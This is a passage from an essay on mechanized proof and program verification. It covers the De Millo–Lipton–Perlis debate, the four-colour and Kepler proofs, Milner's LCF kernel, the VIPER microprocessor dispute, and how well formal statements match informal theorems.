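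In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Allan Pomerantz, a computing manager in Philadelphia, thanked De Millo, Lipton and Perlis for explaining why managers should not look to formal proof for correct programs. Bill Gasarch reports in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) that De Millo and Lipton still stood by their paper at a public discussion in June 2021. According to his account, funding for verification fell after the paper appeared and people discouraged students from entering the field. A verification researcher objected in the comments that hard problems are worth working on, and Gasarch conceded that the paper might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it was, the scarcity of verified software in later decades is poor evidence that its predictions were sound.

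### The replies, and Lipton's later view

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people cannot have good grounds for believing a proof they have not read. W. D. Maurer answered in 1979 that programmers trust the machine code a compiler produces, even though nobody reads it. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan discuss this comparison in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) and quote the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who did not believe in deciding a theorem's correctness by "a general election".

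Asperti and colleagues also answer the complaint that formal proofs are too long. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis. But a proof assistant does not need to expand every proof back to the axioms. Once it has checked a lemma, later proofs can use the lemma in a single line, much as mathematicians cite known results.

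By 2009 computer scientists had also verified some substantial software, including parts of operating systems and most of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. The most persuasive evidence for verification comes from a test that a reader describes in a comment on Lipton's blog. Researchers generated random C programs and looked for compilers that translated them wrongly. They found bugs in every compiler they tried, but found none in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

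The people who build the libraries that Macbeth describes have since formed the kind of community around formal proof that De Millo and colleagues said could not develop. But these are libraries of mathematics, where a result stays useful for a long time. A verification of one company's billing system would probably still attract few readers.

Asperti and colleagues agree that making proofs and programs is a social activity, and they do not want checking to replace it. They suggest that a machine could certify that a theorem is true while people explain why. For this idea they cite "MacKenzie 2005", which is easy to mistake for Donald MacKenzie's paper but refers to an article in *Science* by the science writer Dana Mackenzie.

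The objection about specifications has held up better. Maurer replied that a proof of correctness has two steps, a formal one showing that the program meets its specification and an informal one showing that the specification is what people want. De Millo and colleagues could accept this, since it leaves the second step to human judgment. Gasarch recalls a talk in which Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, proved that a program sorted numbers correctly. Hoare then pointed out that a program printing only zeros would also have met the specification, which required the output to be in order but not to contain the same numbers as the input.

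Lipton's emphasis has changed. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admits to mixed feelings about the paper and says its point is that a proof must explain why a theorem is true as well as show that it is. In *Discussion About Proving*, Lipton (2022) reduces the case to two claims: the correctness of real systems is terribly complex, and mathematical methods of proof are not suited to huge, complex statements. He also asks whether there should be some middle ground. These positions are easier to defend than the original one, because someone can hold them and still accept that an unread proof may deserve belief.

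### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. To prove it, mathematicians suppose that some maps need five colours and consider the smallest of them. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, they could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours had not used. So the smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call a part of a map reducible if they can rule it out in this way. If every map must contain a reducible part, no map needs five colours.

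Alfred Kempe published a proof on these lines in 1879. Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, so Kempe tried to show that all such countries are reducible. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, avoided the difficulty by using a long list of larger parts, each of which a computer showed to be reducible. MacKenzie's companion chapter reports 1,200 hours of computer time and over 1,400 graphs (diagrams of points and links representing parts of maps). Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, gives 1,936 configurations. Appel and Haken later shortened their list, which probably accounts for the difference.

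Critics worried that the program might contain a mistake. They also objected that nobody could check the result by reading it, since even one of the graphs typically needed more analysis than a person could plausibly do unaided. But another large part of the proof, which showed that every map contains something on the list, relied on checking about ten thousand cases by hand. Appel's thirteen-year-old daughter did much of this work. Paulson remarks that nobody seemed bothered about possible errors there, though people also make mistakes in such long, repetitive work.

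The uneven scrutiny supports MacKenzie's claim that acceptance depends on what a community is used to trusting. It is weaker evidence for a clash between formal proof and rigorous argument, because Appel and Haken gave a rigorous argument, not a formal proof, and wrote a special-purpose program to do its calculations. Their critics objected that a person could not read through and check the whole proof.

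In 2005, Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, used the proof assistant Coq to complete a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. It covered both the calculations and the reasoning that people had done by hand, so it dealt with both sources of error. It did not provide a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

### The Kepler conjecture

In the companion chapter, MacKenzie wondered whether Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in August 1998, would be as controversial as Appel and Haken's. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Hales reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements around a single sphere and used computers to rule out any that would be denser.

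An editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit the proof. According to *Science*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and then gave up, saying they were only "99 percent" certain it was correct. Asperti and colleagues put the time at three years and say the referees could not check many low-level components that lacked any general guiding idea. The editors published a shortened version in 2005 and put the unreviewed code and data on the journal's website. Another journal later published the full version.

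Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. He and 21 co-authors completed it in 2014 and published the formal proof in 2017. One reader of Gasarch's report says that this made mathematicians noticeably more confident in the theorem, even though the intermediate steps are as messy as anything De Millo and colleagues complained about. The same reader says this success may be harder to repeat with software. People can check that the formal statement really is the Kepler conjecture, but they often can't check an exact statement of what a large program should do, and that statement keeps changing.

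The episode supports MacKenzie's view that accepting a proof involves decisions that the written argument does not settle. The editors had to decide what to do with a proof that the referees could neither fault nor certify. But the episode also makes the two cultures look less separate, since a mathematician turned to formal proof to satisfy other mathematicians. The two kinds of proof also led to the same conclusion, as the referees had been nearly sure that the theorem was true and the formal proof confirmed it.

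### Belief and understanding

Lipton compares Hales's proof with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the same packing problem in eight dimensions. Hales's formal proof removed a doubt about one theorem. Several mathematicians understood Viazovska's proof within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted its methods to solve the problem in twenty-four dimensions.

Lipton also doubted in 2019 that a formal proof would end the argument over Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix believe Mochizuki's proof contains a flaw that nobody can repair, and Mochizuki says they are wrong. Lipton thought a proof explaining why the conjecture is true might do more to settle the argument. He probably underrated formal proof as a test of correctness, because a complete formal version of Mochizuki's argument would show that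 the disputed step could be made to work. Other number theorists might still learn little from it.

In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised a similar concern about AI in their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

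This complaint applies even to a proof that everyone believes. De Millo and colleagues worried that nobody could trust a proof that nobody had read, but Aaronson accepted VP ≠ VNP before he understood the argument. Understanding depends on people doing further work, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did with their AI model's method, even though it was already correct and they could have posted it as it stood.

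## What mechanized proof leaves to human judgment

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they needed. If a program's specification is poor, even a correct proof that the program meets it can be useless.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the next. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out that program, but not the one in Hoare's example, which prints only zeros. The specification must also require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input.

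Another program cannot fully take over checking the specification, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues, because a program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. Someone would have to write that second statement to express what the users want, and would then have to check whether it does. At some point a person has to judge whether a formula means what people intended. A second specification can still help, since a disagreement between the two may expose a mistake.

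In the companion chapter, MacKenzie reports that specialists in verification accept that a proof relates only the specification and a model of the program or design, and that neither an intention nor a physical machine can be part of it. One interviewee imagined the American president ordering the military to shoot down all incoming Russian missiles, and said that this is "not quite in predicate logic".

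The model of the program can also be wrong. In a review of *Mechanizing Proof* for American Scientist (2002), Brian Hayes gives the example of the statement x = y + 1. If x and y are names for the same place in memory, the statement changes y as well as x, and a proof that ignores this possibility fails. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that applying proof to programs at all is a "category mistake", because programs belong to the physical world. Hayes replies that more ordinary difficulties usually stop a software proof long before this one matters.

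MacKenzie is more concerned about people outside the field, who may take "proven" to mean that a system cannot fail. He notes that fatal accidents involving computers result more often from how people and computers interact than from computer failure. Users who trust the computer too much contribute to these accidents, so an exaggerated claim of proof could be dangerous.

### Which logic to use

People who agree that proofs should be formal still have to choose which rules of logic to use. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, which says that every meaningful statement is either true or false. Constructive logic omits this law, and in it a proof that something exists must show how to construct it.

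For example, classical logic gives a short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2<sup>√2</sup> is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2<sup>2</sup>, or 2, which is rational. The proof does not establish which case holds, so a constructive logician would not accept it as it stands.

Mathematicians once fought over the law of excluded middle, but one designer MacKenzie interviewed in the 1990s called the choice of whether to include it in his prover "a marketing decision". Most specialists treated logics as tools for different jobs. In classical logic, for instance, a contradiction implies every statement, so two conflicting entries in a database would justify any conclusion. Relevance logic blocks that inference, and researchers were automating it for use with databases.

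MacKenzie suspected that this tolerance might not last if large sums of money depended on a chain of formal reasoning. A lawyer could ask an expert witness to justify the logic itself, which is hard to do without circular reasoning. This was speculation, and the only dispute he knew of that led to litigation was about other questions.

### Whether the prover has bugs

Proof checkers and automated theorem provers are programs, so they can contain mistakes. Designers of provers often told MacKenzie about bugs that would have let their systems prove statements they knew to be false. There were not many such bugs, and the designers fixed the ones they found. Nobody described a false result that had been hard to detect, though the designers could only report bugs they had noticed, and none would guarantee that all the bugs were gone.

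One precaution is to verify the prover. Nobody had verified a whole automated theorem prover when MacKenzie wrote, though Hayes mentions work on using the prover ACL2 to prove its own implementation correct. A critic of verification told MacKenzie that this leads to an endless regress, in which people who doubt one "hairy great thing" produce another to verify it.

Another precaution is to have a separate program check the finished proof. Several interviewees recommended this, but few people did it. Many specialists thought that even this would not give certainty, because the two programs might contain the same mistake. Some also mentioned Gödel's result that a consistent formal system able to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

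People who verified systems themselves were less worried about unsound logics and faulty proof tools. One called the risk from an unsound logic "a really tiny bit" and thought the risk from a faulty proof tool only slightly larger. These practitioners worried more that a specification would fail to express what people wanted. Some still insisted on a complete formal proof and an independent check, while others would rather have spent the time on the specification.

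### Milner's trusted core

Robin Milner's design for Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant announced in 1975, is the main technical answer to the worry about bugs. As Paulson (2025) explains in *50 years of proof assistants*, Milner's team wrote the system in ML, a programming language that lets a programmer define a type of data and control which operations can create it. Milner made "theorem" such a type. Only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so every other part of the system has to use them to produce one. Programmers call the small part that contains these rules the kernel.

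A toy version might prove only statements of the form "*m* divides *n*". Its kernel could have three rules: every whole number except 0 divides itself; if *m* divides *n*, it also divides −*n*; and if *m* divides two numbers, it divides their sum. To prove that 7 divides 91, a user could write a procedure that starts from "7 divides 7" and keeps adding sevens. If the procedure miscounts, it may stop at 84 or 98 and give a true theorem the user did not want, but it can never produce "7 divides 92".

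This design prevents a bug in a tactic or search procedure from producing a false theorem. It also saves memory, because the system can discard a proof once it has created the theorem. Large proofs tended to fill the memory of 1970s computers.

The kernel can still contain mistakes. If its programmer forgot to check that the two statements combined by the addition rule concern the same *m*, the kernel might combine "2 divides 2" and "3 divides 3" into "2 divides 5". Users also have to trust the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. If the proof is discarded, outsiders can check the result only by running the whole procedure again. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes K. Hanna's proposal that verifiers agree on a standard format for proofs, so that a program at one site could check a proof from another. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding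 one, so the checking program can be simpler.

Experience also gives users some confidence in a prover. Joshua Tauber, a researcher who used the Larch Prover, makes this point in *Week 5 response*, which he wrote about MacKenzie's work for an MIT course. He observes that Appel and Haken wrote their program for a single proof, but people use, examine and debug a general prover for years. He thinks the prover therefore gets the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said no verification would receive. He adds that the Larch Prover's users keep a script of the hints they gave it, which often makes it easy to verify a system again after its design changes, and this partly answers another of the 1979 objections.

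### How much to leave to the machine

For some kinds of statement, a program can always determine whether the statement is always true by following a fixed method, called a decision procedure. For example, a statement might combine ten simpler ones using only "and", "or" and "not". Each of the ten can be true or false, so a program can try all 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations and check whether the statement is true in every case.

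A decision procedure typically returns "true" or "false" without giving a proof. Some of MacKenzie's interviewees considered such procedures harmless and necessary, since they save the time and skill that a general prover requires. Others wanted the procedures formally verified first, but such verification was rare. One compared using an unverified procedure to selling one's soul to the Devil for power and said, "You've lost proof, in some sense."

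*How much automation do we want?* expresses the same discomfort with a machine that only reports that something is true, but points out that automation can also produce an explicit proof. Such a proof may be enormous. Paulson mentions a 200-terabyte proof, produced by a program that solves logic problems built from "and", "or" and "not", which is too long for anyone to read but could be checked by another program.

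People who mechanize proof have also disagreed about whether a machine should reason as people do. MacKenzie's *The automation of proof* (1995) traces one line of work to artificial intelligence researchers who wanted to imitate human deduction. Other designers of automatic provers thought resemblance to human reasoning was irrelevant. One of their tools was Alan Robinson's resolution rule of 1963, which combines "*p* or *q*" with "not *p*, or *r*" to give "*q* or *r*". To prove a theorem, a program can assume it is false and apply this rule until it reaches a contradiction. In a third line of work, a person guides the proof.

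In *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk describe human guidance that ranges from writing a detailed proof for a program to check to occasionally helping a powerful prover. Tauber classes the Larch Prover as interactive but says its proofs are unlike human ones, so a person can direct a proof even when the machine doesn't reason like a person.

Funding also influenced these tools. Computer security was the main source of money for formal verification until the defence cuts after the Cold War. This funding may be how national security priorities came to shape the prover MacKenzie promised to discuss at Princeton.

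### The VIPER dispute

In 1987, MacKenzie and his colleagues predicted that a court might have to rule on what a proof is. This nearly happened over VIPER, a microprocessor that the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. VIPER had few instructions and stopped when it detected an error.

RSRE described the chip at four levels. The top-level specification stated what each instruction does to the chip's memory and registers (small internal stores). The major-state model divided each instruction into stages, the block model showed the main units and their connections, and the gate-level design gave the individual logic circuits. RSRE wanted a proof that the gate-level design met the top-level specification. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the attempts at this proof for NASA in *Report on the Formal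 Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

| Levels compared | What people did | What they left unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state model | RSRE wrote a proof by hand, which failed because the model contained errors. Avra Cohn at Cambridge then proved the corrected version by machine, in over a million steps. | Anything about arithmetic, which both levels represented by the same unexamined expression |
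| Top level and block model | Cohn derived what the block model does for every instruction. | That these results agree with the top-level specification |
| Block model and gate-level design | RSRE ran simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns. | That the patterns cover every case, and that the full arithmetic unit is correct |

RSRE reduced the number of simulations by ignoring inputs that don't affect the output. An AND gate, for example, gives a low output whenever one input is low, so a single test covers both values of the other input. This method becomes unmanageable for large arithmetic circuits, so RSRE tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

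The models contained several errors. The major-state model checked the previous instruction for errors when it should have checked the one it had just fetched. Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines when translating the block diagram into logic, and deduced plausible results from the faulty version before noticing. The chips themselves seemed to have none of these errors, partly because the manufacturers worked from different documents.

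The top-level specification also had gaps. It did not cover resetting the chip or stopping it when memory failed to respond, so no proof based on it could show that these safety features worked. It defined addition as an operation on strings of bits but did not define which positive and negative numbers the strings stood for, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program added such numbers correctly.

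Charter Technologies, which obtained a licence to sell VIPER technology in January 1988, advertised a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, and that another advertisement, which claimed a proof for the gate-level design, was arguably false. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, accepted in a foreword to their report that the proof was incomplete, but said that careful informal argument, simulation and testing had made his team confident in the design.

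MacKenzie quotes Martyn Thomas's defence of the VIPER proof. Thomas says that the social processes that satisfy mathematicians are good enough for engineers too. He also warns that reserving "proof" for the work of Hilbert's followers would waste a useful word and risk overselling their results.

In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he expected critical defence equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Cohn's critical report reached RSRE the next month, but Charter said it did not see the report until mid-1989. By July 1990 Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in a control system for railway crossings, was threatening to sue Charter and the ministry. These details come from a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) reposted in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*.

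Charter sued the ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that nobody had proved VIPER's design to be a correct implementation of its specification. Charter stopped trading on 2 May. Three weeks later the ministry told Parliament that theoreticians were debating how far VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in its design, and that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it (Hansard, 1991). Charter went bankrupt before the High Court could hear the case.

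In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) interpreted the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. In the later chapter, he adds that a court could hardly have avoided that question, because the two sides disagreed mainly about whether certain kinds of argument counted as proof, and much less about what the verifiers had done.

That may be too strong. Thomas's broader meaning of "proof" would allow informal arguments, but some of the arguments for VIPER were unfinished. For example, Cohn never showed that the block model's results matched the specification. A judge might have decided the case on what a buyer would reasonably have understood from the claims, without defining proof in general. The case does support the insiders' view of where the risks lie. Cohn used HOL, a prover based on Milner's design, and neither Cohn nor Brock and Hunt blamed VIPER's problems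 on a bug in it. The problems were in the models, the specification and the gaps between proofs.

### Whether a formal theorem matches the informal one

Mathematicians who formalize their work also run into the specification problem. An early attempt in the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, used a faulty definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. The result was true only because, under that definition, it applied to no numbers.

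In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) use this case to ask when a formal proof corresponds to an ordinary one. They require that the formal statement adequately represent the original theorem, and that the formal proof follow the original reasoning, preserving how its steps depend on one another.

They illustrate the need for tracking with a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. The proof assumes that *N* is the largest prime and adds 1 to the product of all the whole numbers up to *N*. No number from 2 to *N* divides the result, so the faulty proof concludes that the result must be a larger prime. But if *N* is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct conclusion is that the result has a prime factor larger than *N*. A formal proof of the theorem in Lean would confirm it without making the faulty argument correct.

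The view that an ordinary proof is correct if a corresponding formal proof exists is difficult to apply, because "corresponding" can mean two things. If any formal proof of the same theorem counts, then a bad argument for the theorem passes as easily as a good one. If the formal proof has to follow the same reasoning as the ordinary proof, someone must judge whether it does.

Mathematicians check that a formal statement represents the intended theorem by testing its definitions on examples, much as programmers test software. A definition of "prime", for instance, should accept 7 and reject 9. Each successful test adds evidence that the definition is right, but the tests never prove it. Engineers turned to proof because software testing has the same limitation.

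Tracking is harder to check, because a powerful tactic may complete a step in a way that no person can follow. People who formalize proofs compensate by stating many small intermediate results, which readers can judge one at a time. DeDeo and Duede count 17 labelled results in an ordinary proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about adding members of a set together, and at least 910 definitions and statements in its Lean version. But people writing a formal proof usually also have to use an existing library's definitions, which may not suit the argument and are hard to change because so much other work depends on them.

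How much it matters that a formal proof follows the human argument depends on what people want to know. A railway operator wants to know that a signalling program is safe and has no reason to care whether the proof follows the designer's reasoning. Someone who only wants to know whether VP ≠ VNP has no reason to care either, and mainly needs to check the statement and definitions in Lean. It matters to mathematicians who want to know whether a particular argument works, or to learn from it.

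This difference led to an argument in February 2026, when AI tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly finished a formal proof that a group of mathematicians had been writing, a Lean version of Viazovska's solution to the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. DeDeo and Duede quote Jeremy Avigad, who judged the formalization on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the theorem. The group had taken on the project to understand Viazovska's results better and to build libraries for later work.
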